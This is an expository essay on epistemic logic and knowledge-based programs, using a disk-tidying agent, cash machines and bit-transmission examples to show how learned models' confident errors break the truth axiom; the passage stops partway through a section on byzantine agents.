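# Letting AI agents act only on what they know, and when the axioms of knowledge fail

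## What it means in logic for an agent to know something

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. It gives exact rules for working out what follows from sentences such as "the agent knows that the door is locked". Georg Henrik von Wright began its modern form in the early 1950s, and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) was the first book-length treatment. The philosophers who took it up in the 1960s argued mostly about which axioms knowledge obeys. Computer scientists and economists later took up the more practical question of what an agent has to know before it acts. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) ask what a robot needs to know to open a safe, and when a database should answer "I don't know".

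In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on information, such as a person, a robot, a cash machine, or a program with permission to delete files. Some programs let an agent act only when it knows that a certain condition holds, and they rely on whatever the logic assumes about knowledge. The two most important assumptions are that whatever an agent knows is true, and that an agent which knows p, and knows that p implies q, also knows q. These assumptions are much riskier when the agent's information comes from a learned model, meaning a component fitted to data, such as a neural network or a language model, which can be wrong without any sign of uncertainty.

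### Possible worlds and the folder

The standard account of knowledge goes back to Hintikka. A possible world is one complete way things could be, given the agent's information. The agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent cannot rule out. *A Model for Knowledge*, the chapter in which Fagin and colleagues present this account, gives the example of a person walking through sunny San Francisco with no news of the weather in London. San Francisco is sunny in every world this person considers possible, but London is sunny in some and rainy in others. So the person knows that San Francisco is sunny but does not know whether London is. An agent knows more as it rules out more worlds. A reliable report of sun in London, for example, would rule out the worlds where it rains there, and the person would then know that London is sunny too.

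Now take an agent that tidies a disk. It may delete a folder only when it knows that the folder is backed up, and all it can look at is a status line from the backup tool. There are three ways things could stand:

- World 1: the folder is backed up, and the line says "done".
- World 2: the folder is not backed up, and the line still says "done". Perhaps the tool crashed just after printing the word.
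- World 3: the folder is not backed up, and the line says "failed".

The agent's local state, which is all the information it can use when it chooses an action, determines which of these worlds it can rule out. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, notes that the details vary with the application, so the local state might be the whole contents of a memory or the full sequence of events the agent has observed. In the folder example, it is one word on a status line. Two situations are indistinguishable to an agent when its local state is the same in both, so the agent can't distinguish world 1 from world 2, but it can distinguish world 3 from either. Fagin and colleagues admit that the term "indistinguishable" is a little loose, since an agent may be able to describe the difference between worlds 1 and 2 perfectly well and still lack the information to tell which of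 them it is in.

Write R(w) for the set of worlds that the agent considers possible when w is the actual world. Here R(1) and R(2) are both {1, 2}, and R(3) is {3}. The knowledge operator K then has a short definition:

*K p is true at world w exactly when p is true at every world in R(w).*

Let p be "the folder is backed up" and suppose world 1 is actual. The agent reads "done", and the folder is backed up. But R(1) contains world 2, where p is false, so K p is false and the agent does not know p. K p is false in world 2 for the same reason. In world 3 the agent knows that the folder is *not* backed up. The agent therefore doesn't know in any world that the folder is safe to delete, and if a program makes it wait until it knows, it will wait forever. This is the right result, because the status line can be wrong. To know p, the agent needs information that differs between worlds 1 and 2,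 such as the contents of the backup.

### Two ways to lose a world

The verdict would change if world 2 were not there, so it matters who decides which worlds to include. In an example from Moses, Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and it arrives at time 2. If the network sometimes loses or delays messages, Alice does not know at time 2 that hers has arrived. If the network always delivers in exactly one step, she does know. Her experience and the actual events are the same in both cases, and only what could have happened differs. Moses makes the same point with a lamp switch in the "on" position, which "knows" that the lamp is lit only if the system contains no case of a burnt-out bulb (or a faulty cord or plug). Attributing knowledge to a switch is odd, but the definition allows it because knowledge, so defined, depends only on what the local state rules out.

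The folder works the same way. If the backup tool prints "done" only after it has finished, world 2 is impossible. Then R(1) is {1}, and an agent that reads "done" knows that the folder is backed up. Whether world 2 is possible depends on the tool, and whoever models the situation has to get this right.

But world 2 can also be left out for a much worse reason. Suppose that the agent interprets the line through a learned model, and that in all the training examples the word "done" went with a finished backup. The model now treats "done" as proof that the backup finished. The tool can still crash, so world 2 is still possible, but the model excludes it. Let R′(w) be the set of worlds that the model treats as possible in world w. Then R′(1) is {1}, R′(2) is also {1}, and R′(3) is {3}.

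This does no harm if world 1 is actual. But if world 2 is actual, the folder is not backed up, even though it is backed up in the only world the model considers possible. The test for K then comes out positive on the model's own worlds, so the model treats the false statement that the folder is backed up as known. This is a confident error, a false statement that a learned model treats as settled. How often trained models make such errors is an empirical question that logic cannot answer.

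| Actual world | Backed up? | Status line | Agent that keeps world 2 in view | Learned model that has dropped world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | "done" | considers 1 and 2 possible; does not know | considers only 1 possible; takes itself to know, and is right |
| 2 | no | "done" | considers 1 and 2 possible; does not know | considers only 1 possible; takes itself to know, and is wrong |
| 3 | no | "failed" | considers only 3 possible; knows there is no backup | considers only 3 possible; takes itself to know there is no backup, and is right |

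### The axioms, and the two systems built from them

An axiom of knowledge is a pattern that is supposed to hold whatever statements replace p and q. Each of the usual axioms corresponds to a condition on R, so one can argue about either the axiom or the worlds and reach the same conclusion. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) both set out the correspondence. The letters and digits in the first column are the traditional labels. The label K for closure is unrelated to the operator K, though the two are often confused.

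| Axiom | In symbols | What R must satisfy | S5 | KD45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure (K) | if K p and K(p → q), then K q | nothing | yes | yes |
| Truth (T) | if K p, then p | every world w is in R(w) | yes | no |
| Consistency (D) | if K p, then not K(not p) | no R(w) is empty | yes | yes |
| Positive introspection (4) | if K p, then K(K p) | if t is in R(s) and u is in R(t), then u is in R(s) | yes | yes |
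| Negative introspection (5) | if not K p, then K(not K p) | if t and u are in R(s), then u is in R(t) | yes | yes |

S5 is the usual logic of knowledge in computer science, and it follows automatically when R is defined as sameness of local state. Every situation matches itself in local state; if s matches t, then t matches s; and if s matches t and t matches u, then s matches u. These three properties make R an equivalence relation, which sorts the worlds into separate cells, here {1, 2} and {3}. All five rows of the table then hold.

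KD45 is the usual logic of belief, with B written in place of K. It keeps the other axioms of S5 but replaces the truth axiom with the weaker requirement of consistency. An agent may believe falsehoods, but it may not believe both a statement and its denial. Fagin and colleagues, like many others, use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. Like Hintikka, they distinguish belief from knowledge precisely by the failure of the truth axiom.

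The introspection axioms are more disputed. Hintikka rejected negative introspection, which requires an agent to be fully aware of its own ignorance. On his account, an agent's alternatives include situations in which it has learned more than it knows now. The present situation is no longer an alternative from those situations, so the relation is not symmetric. His logic of knowledge is closest to S4, which is S5 without negative introspection. Timothy Williamson has argued against positive introspection too, for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation.

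Both hold for the folder agent, and negative introspection is the useful one. In world 1 the agent does not know that the folder is backed up. Because K p is false at both of the worlds it considers possible, it also knows that it does not know. It therefore has grounds to hold off deleting the folder and check whether it is backed up.

There is no such warning with the learned model. Its relation R′ meets every condition for KD45, since no set is empty and both introspection conditions hold at every world. It fails the condition for truth only at world 2, which is not in R′(2). The agent cannot detect this failure by introspection. When it believes p, it also believes that it believes p and that its belief is correct. The second of these holds in every KD45 model. Take any world t that the agent considers possible at s. The condition for negative introspection, applied to t twice, puts t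 in R(t), so anything the agent believes at t is true at t. The agent therefore never considers a world possible in which it is mistaken.

The phrase "takes itself to know" can mislead, because an agent can believe p without believing that it knows p. Suppose a designer puts both operators into one model, with K for what the status line really settles and B for what the learned model treats as settled. In world 2, B p is true but B(K p) is false, because the learned model treats only world 1 as possible, and K p is false there since the status line does not settle p. The learned model is wrong about the folder but not about whether it knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1993 result by Frans Voorbraak that generalizes this. If K obeys negative introspection, B is consistent, and an agent believes whatever it knows, then B(K p) implies K p, so the agent never wrongly believes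 that it knows something. Suppose K p is false. Then the agent knows that K p is false, so it believes that K p is false, and by consistency it does not believe K p.

The problem gets worse if we add the conviction principle, that an agent which believes p also believes that it knows p. Then B p implies K p, and by the truth axiom every belief is true. Together these principles rule out confident error, which is what we want to describe, so we have to drop one. The cleanest choice is to drop the conviction principle for the designer's K. "Takes itself to know p" can then mean B p, that p is true at every world the learned model includes, since those are the only worlds the model can use when it applies the knowledge test to itself.

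### Why the truth axiom and closure hold when they do

The truth axiom stands or falls with the presence of the actual world.

*If w is in R(w), and K p is true at w, then p is true at every world in R(w), so p is true at w.*

*If w is not in R(w), let p be a statement that is false at w and true everywhere else; then K p is true at w, and p is false.*

The second line is the one that matters for learned models. When the actual world is left out, most known statements may well still be true in practice, but at least one is no longer guaranteed to be true. In the folder example, that is the statement the agent has to check before it deletes.

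Closure needs no such condition.

*Suppose p and p → q are both true at every world in some set X.*

*Then q is true at every world in X, so an agent that considers exactly the worlds in X possible knows q.*

Closure holds no matter what X contains, even if X leaves out the actual world. X can even be empty, in which case the agent "knows" every statement, including contradictions. *A Model for Knowledge* says that closure and a companion rule, that agents know everything true throughout the model, seem "forced on us by the possible-worlds approach itself".

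Game theorists and economists treat statements as sets of worlds, which makes the difference easier to see. "The folder is backed up" becomes the set E = {1}, and KE is the set of worlds at which the agent knows E. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, writes the truth axiom as KE ⊆ E, meaning that E is the case in every world where the agent knows E. For the agent that keeps world 2 in view, KE is empty, so the axiom holds trivially. For the learned model, KE is {1, 2}, so the axiom fails because world 2 is not in E. Rathke's version of closure says that if E ⊆ F then KE ⊆ KF, so the agent knows F wherever it knows E. The learned model satisfies this condition, but closure also extends its error. If the folder's being backed up means that deleting it loses nothing, the model in world 2 also takes itself to know that deleting it loses nothing.

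Closure would fail for an agent that did not draw every conclusion that follows from what it knows. In a well-known puzzle, children have to work out from one another's answers whether they have mud on their own foreheads. Fagin and colleagues remark that a child who is not especially bright might have all the information required and still not draw the conclusion. Under the possible-worlds definition, that child still knows the conclusion, because it follows from the child's information. The definition therefore makes every agent know all the consequences of what it knows, a property logicians call logical omniscience.

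It is easy to build an agent that falls short of this. Suppose an agent in world 3 stores its information as a list of sentences and knows exactly what is on the list. The list contains only "the line says 'failed'" and "if the line says 'failed', the folder is not backed up". Both are true, so the truth axiom holds. But "the folder is not backed up", which follows from them, is not on the list, so closure fails. No set of worlds can represent what this agent knows, because the missing sentence is true in every world where both entries are true.

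The two axioms therefore fail for different reasons. In world 2, what the learned model takes itself to know is closed under logical consequence, but its set of possible worlds leaves out the actual one. The list agent has made no mistake about the world, but its information does not behave like a set of worlds. Adding world 2 back to the learned model's set would fix the first failure but not the second. Handling reasoners like the list agent requires changing the possible-worlds model itself, and Fagin and colleagues devote two later chapters of their book to ways of doing that.

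## Programs that test what an agent knows

An ordinary program chooses actions by testing things the agent can look up, such as the value of a variable or the word on a status line. A knowledge-based program has guards that are statements about what the agent knows, where a guard is the condition a program tests before it allows an action. Halpern, in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, compares the two in a very small case:

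```
do forever   if x = 0      then y := y + 1   end
do forever   if K(x = 0)   then y := y + 1   end
```

If the agent can read x, the two programs behave identically, because whenever x is 0, the agent knows it. If the agent can read only y, and x may start at any number, the agent never knows that x is 0, even when it is, so the second program never changes y. If x is hidden but always starts at 0, the agent knows this without looking, and y grows forever. The second program has the same text in all three cases, but the context differs. "Context" is Halpern's term for the possible starting states, the behaviour of the environment, the effects of actions and any restriction on which histories count.

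The rule for the folder looks like this:

```
do forever   if K(backed up)   then delete the folder   end
```

An ordinary program might instead delete the folder if the status line reads "done". That program does what the rule requires if the line is always right. If the backup tool can crash just after printing "done", the right ordinary program never deletes anything. If the agent can also open the backup and compare the files, the program should test whether the files match. An ordinary program implements a knowledge-based program if its concrete tests are true exactly when the knowledge tests would be. The designer can therefore write the rule once, then work out what evidence is good enough for each context.

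### Sending one bit over an unreliable line

A standard example has two agents. A sender has a bit, 0 or 1, which a receiver needs, and any message may get lost. Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023), in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs*, write the program as two rules:

- If the sender does not know that the receiver knows the bit, it sends the bit.
- If the receiver knows the bit, and does not know that the sender knows this, it sends an acknowledgement.

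The sender can see the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived. The receiver can see only its own copy of the bit, which starts out empty. Suppose the bit is 1.

| Stage | Sender sees | Receiver sees | Receiver knows the bit? | Sender knows that the receiver knows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing has arrived | bit 1, no acknowledgement | empty copy | no | no |
| 2. The bit has arrived | bit 1, no acknowledgement | 1 | yes | no |
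| 3. The acknowledgement has arrived | bit 1, acknowledgement | 1 | yes | yes |

At stage 1 the receiver's copy is empty whether the bit is 0 or 1, so the receiver doesn't know the bit. The sender keeps sending until a message gets through.

At stage 2 the receiver knows the bit, because no run of this program puts a wrong value in the copy. The sender sees the same thing as before, so it keeps sending. The receiver can't tell stage 2 from stage 3, and at stage 2 the sender doesn't yet know that the bit has arrived, so the receiver sends an acknowledgement.

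At stage 3 the sender has an acknowledgement, which it can have only if the receiver has the bit, so it stops sending. The receiver still cannot rule out stage 2, so it goes on acknowledging forever.

The sender's knowledge test is true exactly when the sender has received no acknowledgement, and the receiver's is true exactly when its copy is not empty. So the implementation is an ordinary program in which the sender sends the bit until an acknowledgement arrives, and the receiver acknowledges whenever its copy is not empty.

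### Why a program can have no implementation, one or many

The sender learns something from the acknowledgement only because the receiver's rule lets it acknowledge only bits it knows. If the receiver sent acknowledgements at random, the sender would learn nothing from them. The sender's knowledge therefore depends on what the program makes the receiver do, which depends on what the receiver knows.

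The same circle appears in every knowledge-based program. A run is the complete history of one execution. What an agent knows depends on which runs are possible, but that depends on what the agents do, and they decide what to do by testing what they know. *Knowledge-Based Asynchronous Programming* (de Haan, Hesselink and Renardel de Lavalette, 2004) calls this a "vicious circle". We can check a single run of an ordinary program by looking at the local state at each step, but this doesn't work for a knowledge-based program because the answer to a knowledge test also depends on all the other runs.

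Halpern's definition, which comes from his work with Fagin, Moses and Vardi, turns the circle into an equation. Take any candidate set of runs H and use it to answer the knowledge tests: K p is true in a local state if p is true at every point of H where the agent has that local state. With its tests answered, the program behaves like an ordinary one, so we can run it in the context and collect all the runs it produces. The candidate is a solution if this gives back the same set:

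*H = all runs of the program when H answers its knowledge tests.*

Some equations of this kind have no solution. For example, an agent can switch on a lamp but can't see it, and has neither a clock nor a memory. The lamp starts off, and the program is "if K(the lamp is off), switch it on". If the lamp is on at some point in some run, the agent can never rule out being at that point, because its local state never changes. It therefore never knows that the lamp is off and never switches it on, so the lamp is never on. But if the lamp is never on, the agent always knows that it is off, and switches it on. Both cases are contradictory, so the program has no implementation. Knapp and colleagues use a rule with the same contradiction inside a larger program.

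They also give a program with two solutions. An agent can turn a dial but can't see it, and the dial starts at 0. If the agent knows that the dial is not at 1, it turns the dial to 3. If it knows that the dial is not at 3, it turns the dial to 1. Suppose the dial can reach 1 but never 3. Then the agent always knows that the dial is not at 3, so it can turn the dial to 1. It never knows that the dial is not at 1, so it never turns the dial to 3. This solution is consistent, but so is the one in which the dial can reach 3 but never 1, and nothing in the program favours either.

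If we change the second rule to turn the dial to 2 instead of 1, and add a third rule that allows a turn to 1 whatever the agent knows, the program has just one solution. The dial can now reach 1, so the agent never knows that it is not at 1 and never turns it to 3. The agent therefore knows that the dial is not at 3, and may turn it to 2.

De Haan and colleagues prefer to give every program exactly one meaning. They start by treating every state as reachable, answer the tests, work out which states are then reachable, and repeat. On the two-solution dial program this alternates without settling, and Knapp and colleagues calculate that the method produces an agent that never turns the dial. But if the dial never moved, the agent would know both conditions and would have to turn it. This contradiction seems too serious to accept for the sake of a unique meaning, since the rule is supposed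 to tie action to knowledge. Knapp and colleagues instead work out what must happen and what cannot happen, which leaves the dial program undecided.

### When there is exactly one implementation

*Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013) states that a program has a unique implementation if every agent always knows the current time, which makes the system synchronous, and the knowledge tests are about the present. What an agent knows at step 5 then depends only on which states are possible at step 5, and these depend only on the actions at steps 0 to 4. So we can answer the tests one step at a time, starting at step 0. If the lamp agent has a clock, it knows at step 0 that the lamp is off and switches it on. From step 1 it knows that the lamp is on, and does nothing more.

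A program can have a unique implementation without meeting this condition. The bit-transmission program has one, although its agents can't tell the time. It meets a broader condition from *Knowledge-based programs*, by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi. As Knapp and colleagues explain it, whenever an agent doesn't know something, the program must already have been able to reach a state that shows why.

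A program can have exactly one implementation and still be unsafe. Suppose that one agent deletes a folder if it knows that the backup exists, while another deletes the backup to free space if it knows that the folder exists. Both copies exist at the start, and the agents have clocks and act at the same moment. At step 0 each agent knows that the other copy exists, so both delete and the files are gone. Each agent's knowledge was correct when it acted, but the program should have tested whether the agent knew that the other copy would remain.

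Testing instead whether the other copy will still exist after the step prevents the loss. But this test is about the future, so the guarantee of a unique implementation no longer applies, and the program in fact has two. In one, the first agent deletes the folder, so the second can't know that the folder will remain and leaves the backup alone. In the other, the second agent deletes the backup, and the first leaves the folder alone for the same reason.

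### Finding the concrete tests

*Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) describes a way to find implementations by guessing and checking. The designer replaces each knowledge test with a concrete condition on what the agent has observed, then gives the resulting ordinary program to a model checker, a tool that determines whether a formal model of a system has a stated property. Here the property is that every time the program uses a condition, the condition has the same truth value as the knowledge test it replaced. If the two ever differ, the model checker produces a run in which they do. The designer uses this run to improve the guess and tries again.

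In the folder example, the designer might guess "the line says 'done'" as the test for K(backed up). If the model includes the crash, the checker finds a run in which the line says "done" but the agent doesn't know that the folder is backed up. A guess can also be too cautious. "The files match and the line says 'done'" may miss cases where matching files are enough on their own. This error doesn't harm the folder, but the agent misses chances to act on what it knows. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden suggest starting with a condition that is clearly sufficient for knowledge and using "or" to widen it each time the checker finds a case it misses.

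They tried this on a protocol for anonymous broadcasting, in which two participants who send at the same time can collide and spoil each other's messages. The model checker MCK helped them find unexpected situations in which a participant can tell whether a collision has occurred. It also revealed cases where the protocol finishes and a participant still can't be sure that its message got through, although it may think this very likely.

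Other work automates more of the process. Huang and van der Meyden extended MCK to compute the concrete conditions for programs that always end and meet their condition for uniqueness. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (van der Meyden and Vardi, 2013) starts from a requirement such as "send an acknowledgement as soon as you know that the message has been received". For a single agent, its algorithm decides whether any program can meet the requirement and constructs one if so. In the worst case, this is no harder than the same problem for an agent that can see everything. *An SMT-based Approach to the Verification of Knowledge-Based Programs* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2024) translates questions about programs with knowledge tests into ordinary first-order logic so that automatic solvers can answer them.

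All of these methods depend on the accuracy of the model they start from. If the designer forgets that the backup tool can crash, the model checker will wrongly accept "done" as a good test.

### When extra information breaks a program

Beverly Sanders noticed that a knowledge-based program that meets its specification can stop meeting it when the designer strengthens the initial condition, that is, rules out some starting states. This can't happen to an ordinary program whose specification is a property of each run, since fewer starting states can only remove runs. In a knowledge-based program, removing runs can also give an agent knowledge, and the agent may then act differently. In Halpern's example with the hidden x, let y start at 0. If x can start at any value, y never becomes 1. If x must start at 0, the agent knows this, and y becomes 1 at the first step.

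Halpern replies that this depends on what it means for a program to be correct under an initial condition. Sanders considers only the context in which every starting state that satisfies the condition is possible. Halpern would also require the program to be correct for every smaller set of those states. Strengthening the condition can't make such a program fail, because the states that satisfy the stronger condition are one of those smaller sets.

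Halpern also argues that, even on Sanders's definition, the properties we lose are unimportant or ones we ought to lose. "The agent never deletes the folder" is true when the tool can crash and false when the tool is reliable, and nobody would want to preserve it. We care that the agent never deletes a folder that isn't backed up. This holds in every context, because the agent deletes only when K(backed up) is true, and by the truth axiom the folder is then backed up. Halpern says knowledge tests are often meant to ensure properties of this kind.

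His argument is weaker for properties that require something good to happen eventually. One of his own examples is the muddy children puzzle. Suppose two children both have muddy foreheads, and their father tells them that at least one of them does. He then repeatedly asks whether they know that they are muddy. Each child sees mud on the other and at first answers "no". The second child can then reason that if her own forehead were clean, the first would have seen no mud and answered "yes". So she must be muddy, and the first child can reason the same way.

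Suppose the father says instead that the first child is muddy. This is more informative, but the first child will answer "yes" whatever the second child looks like, so the second never finds out whether it is muddy. Halpern points out that this is a fact about the puzzle and not a flaw in the formalism. Still, the puzzle is about how the children find out, and here one of them doesn't. When an agent gets more information, a knowledge test still keeps its action safe, but the designer has to check again that the agent will still get to act.

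Halpern defends this way of writing programs partly by its results. For the problem of sending a sequence of bits over a faulty channel, it produced variants of well-known programs. For Byzantine agreement, in which processes must agree on a value even though some of them are faulty, it produced new programs that need as few rounds as possible.

### Knowledge-based programs as plans

A single agent can use a knowledge-based program as a plan. Lang and Zanuttini (2013), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, give the example of a system with three components. The agent knows at the start that component 1 works exactly when components 2 and 3 both work, and that 2 and 3 do not both work. So component 1 is broken, and there are three possibilities for the others: both are broken, only 2 is broken, or only 3 is broken. The program applies the same two lines to each component i in turn:

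```
if not K(i works) and not K(i is broken)   then test i
if K(i is broken)                          then repair i
```

The agent knows that component 1 is broken, so it repairs that component without testing it. It doesn't know whether component 2 works, so it tests that one. If component 2 works, component 3 must be broken, and the agent repairs it without a test. If component 2 is broken, the agent repairs it and then has to test component 3, which could be working or broken.

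An ordinary plan, in Lang and Zanuttini's sense, can branch only on the result of the test it has just made. The equivalent ordinary plan here is:

```
repair 1; test 2
if 2 is broken   then repair 2; test 3; if 3 is broken then repair 3
else             repair 3
```

This plan is hardly longer, but it works only if the agent starts with this information. If the agent started with different information, someone would have to write a new plan, whereas the knowledge-based program could stay as it is.

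For any given starting information, every knowledge-based program has an equivalent ordinary plan, but that plan can be far longer. Lang and Zanuttini prove that some planning problems have knowledge-based plans of polynomial size but no ordinary plans of polynomial size. Their proof uses a program of size polynomial in n that runs for 2^(2^n) − 1 steps before stopping. It can run this long because n true-or-false variables give 2^n possible worlds, and the agent's knowledge is one of the 2^(2^n) − 1 nonempty sets of those worlds. An ordinary plan of polynomial size has only about 2^n configurations times its length, so in a run that long it would repeat a configuration and never stop.

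For plans without loops, their result assumes that circuits of polynomial size can't solve every problem in NP (the problems whose solutions are easy to check), which most complexity theorists accept. A short knowledge-based plan takes more work to run, because the agent must work out what follows from everything it has learned so far, while an ordinary plan compares a test result with a stored value. Lang and Zanuttini also assume that a test never gives a wrong answer.

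### Two meanings of "knowledge precondition"

Their plan assumes that the agent can repair component 3 once it decides to. Robert Moore and Leora Morgenstern studied what an agent has to know before it can carry out an action, which they called a knowledge precondition. For example, a robot can't open a combination safe unless it knows the combination. Lochbaum's *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* builds on their work. To pick up a particular tower of blocks, she writes, an agent needs a free hand, but it also has to know how to pick up towers and be able to identify the right one. In another of her examples, an expert tells an apprentice to remove a flywheel. The apprentice first asks how to do it and later asks where the second screw is, because he needs both answers to do the job.

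The guards in this section instead require the agent to know that some condition for the action holds. An agent that has permission to delete a folder and knows the right command and the folder's location knows enough to delete it, but may not know that the folder is backed up. A robot that knows the safe's combination may not know whether the owner has agreed to have the safe opened. From here on, "knowledge precondition" means a condition that an agent must know holds before it acts.

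## Knowledge as an outside observer ascribes it

The definition of knowledge can stay the same when part of an agent is a learned model. Knowledge is then a fact about the whole system, which the designer works out from the set of possible runs and the agent's local state in each, regardless of the agent's confidence. Suppose the model assigns "the folder is backed up" a probability of 0.9999, but in some possible run the agent has the same local state and there is no backup. Then the agent doesn't know that the folder is backed up.

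Moses calls this definition "completely external", which is why it can apply even to a lamp switch. In another of his examples, four agents stand in a row, each with a number, and agent 1 must print the largest number and nothing else. Its own number is 75. A message tells it that agent 2 has 100, which is in fact the largest. Whether agent 1 may now print 100 depends on things it can't see:

- If it could have received the same message while agent 3 had 150, it doesn't know the maximum and has to wait.
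- If every agent passes to its left the larger of its own number and the one it received, this one message is enough.
- If no number can be larger than 100, the message is also enough.
- If there might be a fifth agent, even all four numbers are not enough.

With a clock, agent 1 can also learn from not receiving a message. Suppose a message takes one time step and agents forward only numbers larger than any they have already sent. If agent 1 knows the farthest agent is three steps away, and it has heard of no number above 100 by time 3, it knows that 100 is the maximum.

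Agent 1's certainty in these cases doesn't affect whether printing 100 is safe. This is the best reason for leaving confidence out of the definition of knowledge. The designer then doesn't have to trust anything the agent reports about itself.

### The knowledge of preconditions principle

Most requirements don't mention knowledge. For example, a bank wants its cash machines to pay only customers who have enough money in their accounts. Moses's *knowledge of preconditions principle* turns such rules into rules about knowledge. If a condition has to hold whenever an agent performs an action, the agent has to know that the condition holds whenever it performs the action.

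To make the statement exact, Moses calls a set of possible runs a system and a moment in one of those runs a point.

- A statement p is a *necessary condition* for an action if p is true at every point of the system where the agent performs the action.
- An action is *conscious* if the agent's local state completely determines whether the agent performs it. If the local state is the same at two points, the agent performs the action at both or at neither.

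"Conscious" is a technical term here and implies no awareness.

*Theorem: if an action is conscious and p is a necessary condition for it, then K p is also a necessary condition for it.*

The proof supposes that K p is not a necessary condition and shows that p isn't one either:

1. At some point x, the agent performs the action although K p is false.
2. By the definition of K, there is a point y where the agent has the same local state as at x and p is false.
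3. The action is conscious, so the agent also performs it at y.
4. The agent therefore performs the action at a point where p is false, so p is not a necessary condition.

Nothing in the proof depends on timing, on the network or on how the agent works inside.

Moses applies it to a cash machine. Alice has plenty of money in her account, but today the machine can't reach the bank, so it refuses her withdrawal. In another possible run, a customer with an empty account asks for the same sum while the line is down. The machine's local state is the same in both runs, so if it paid Alice, it would also pay that customer and break the bank's rule. It can keep the rule only by refusing both of them. When the line is working, the bank's reply differs between the two runs, and the machine can pay Alice because it knows that she has the money.

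The theorem doesn't make a badly designed system safe. If a machine sometimes pays people with empty accounts, then having money is not a necessary condition for payment in that system, and the theorem implies nothing about what the machine knows. The theorem also doesn't determine when an agent should act, since a machine that never pays anyone satisfies it. It is mainly useful to designers for finding mistakes, by looking for a point where the agent acts and another point, which the agent can't distinguish from the first, where the condition fails.

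Moses expects the principle to hold well beyond computing. A jellyfish that never stings its own flesh needs some way to tell that flesh from anything else, and a legal system that jails only the guilty needs judges who know that the defendant is guilty. This is a strict requirement, because a judge doesn't know the defendant is guilty if an innocent person could have faced the same evidence. Real courts convict on such evidence, so they must be following a weaker rule than "jail only the guilty". A probabilistic version of the principle covers rules that allow a small chance of error.

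### What a learned model knows on this view

Suppose that the agent that tidies the disk sees the backup tool only as a screenshot. A neural network reads the screenshot and gives the verdict "yes" (backed up) or "no" (not backed up). Three situations are possible:

| Situation | Screenshot | Backed up? | Network's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "done" | yes | yes |
| 2 | "failed" | no | no |
| 3 | "done, 1 folder skipped" | no | yes |

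The network makes a confident error in situation 3. If the agent's local state contains only the verdict, the agent can't distinguish situation 1 from situation 3. It therefore doesn't know in situation 1 that the folder is backed up, although the verdict there is right. By the knowledge of preconditions principle, it can't delete the folder in situation 1 without also deleting it in situation 3. On this view, one possible run with an error removes the agent's knowledge in every run that looks the same to it, whether the error occurs daily or once in ten years.

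Both axioms survive, since the definition of knowledge hasn't changed. But the truth axiom is easy to satisfy when the agent knows so little.

The designer can give the agent more knowledge by counting the screenshot as part of its local state. That state then differs across all three situations, and the agent knows in each whether the folder is backed up. In situation 3, it "knows" that there is no backup even though its network's verdict is that there is one. Moses accepts such consequences, since on his definition an agent doesn't have to compute what it knows. But an agent that goes by the verdict alone doesn't use the pixels, so it is doubtful that they belong in its local state. If they do, the agent knows a great deal that it has no way to act on. Someone still has to find a test on the pixels that is true in situation 1 and false in situation 3, which the network was meant to provide.

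Choosing which runs to include is similarly difficult. The designer of a cash machine can list the ways a line can fail, but nobody can list all the screenshots that a network would misread. If the designer includes every physically possible run, the agent knows almost nothing, but leaving out runs that seem far-fetched may mean ascribing knowledge that the agent lacks.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has proposed a definition that also ignores confidence but depends on what the agent could do. A policy assigns an action to every possible environment. An agent knows a fact if, given any two policies it could carry out, it could also follow one when the fact holds and the other when it doesn't. So an agent that could either delete or keep the folder knows whether there is a backup if it could delete the folder exactly when there is one. This definition agrees with Moses's for an agent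 that has at least two actions and can carry out every policy based on its local state, because such an agent can make its policy depend on a fact exactly when its local state always settles whether the fact holds. The definitions differ when the agent has fewer options. An agent with only one possible action knows every fact, which Garrabrant finds weird. An agent with a real choice can't know its own action, since it can't follow the policy of doing something exactly when it doesn't do it. A network that is wrong in a few environments gives the agent partial knowledge in Garrabrant's terms, because the agent can correlate its action with the fact but can't reliably make the action depend on it.

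### Actions chosen at random

Many agents built on language models don't perform conscious actions in Moses's sense. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same local state can lead to a deletion in one run and not in another.

The theorem can fail for such an agent. Suppose it reads "done", which leaves open whether the folder is backed up, and then deletes the folder if a coin lands heads. If the folder is backed up in every run where the coin lands heads, the agent never deletes without a backup, yet it never knows that there is one. This requires the coin to carry information about the backup that is missing from the agent's local state, which a good source of randomness would not do.

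If the coin is independent of the folder, the proof works with a small change. Suppose that the agent deletes the folder at x, and that its local state is the same at y, where there is no backup. Then in some possible run it deletes the folder at y too. This argument requires that the local state determine which actions have a probability above zero, and that p be about something settled before the agent chooses. The designer could also count the result of the coin toss as part of the local state, which makes the action conscious again. Because the coin is independent, its result tells the agent nothing about the folder. Moses notes that his theorem as stated doesn't cover asynchronous systems, but that variants of it cover both these and nondeterministic programs.

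Sampling makes the requirement harder to meet in practice. Even if the agent deletes the folder only once in a million samples, it has to know there is a backup when it does. A sampler often leaves a small chance of choosing actions to which the model gives a very low score. To rule them out, the designer needs something outside the sampler, such as ordinary code that blocks the delete command unless the guard is true.

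### When an agent's memories may be false

So far the agent could at least rely on its own records. Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019), in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, drop this assumption. They study byzantine agents, which can depart from their programs in any way and can also record things that never happened. At most f agents become faulty in any one run, and no agent can see directly which ones. The agents are asynchronous, meaning that they have no access to a common clock. Kuznets and colleagues state a theorem of theirs about what such agents can know. If f is at least 1, an agent whose perception may be arbitrarily faulty

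- never knows that a particular event has occurred, and
- never knows that it is correct, meaning that no fault has happened to it so far.

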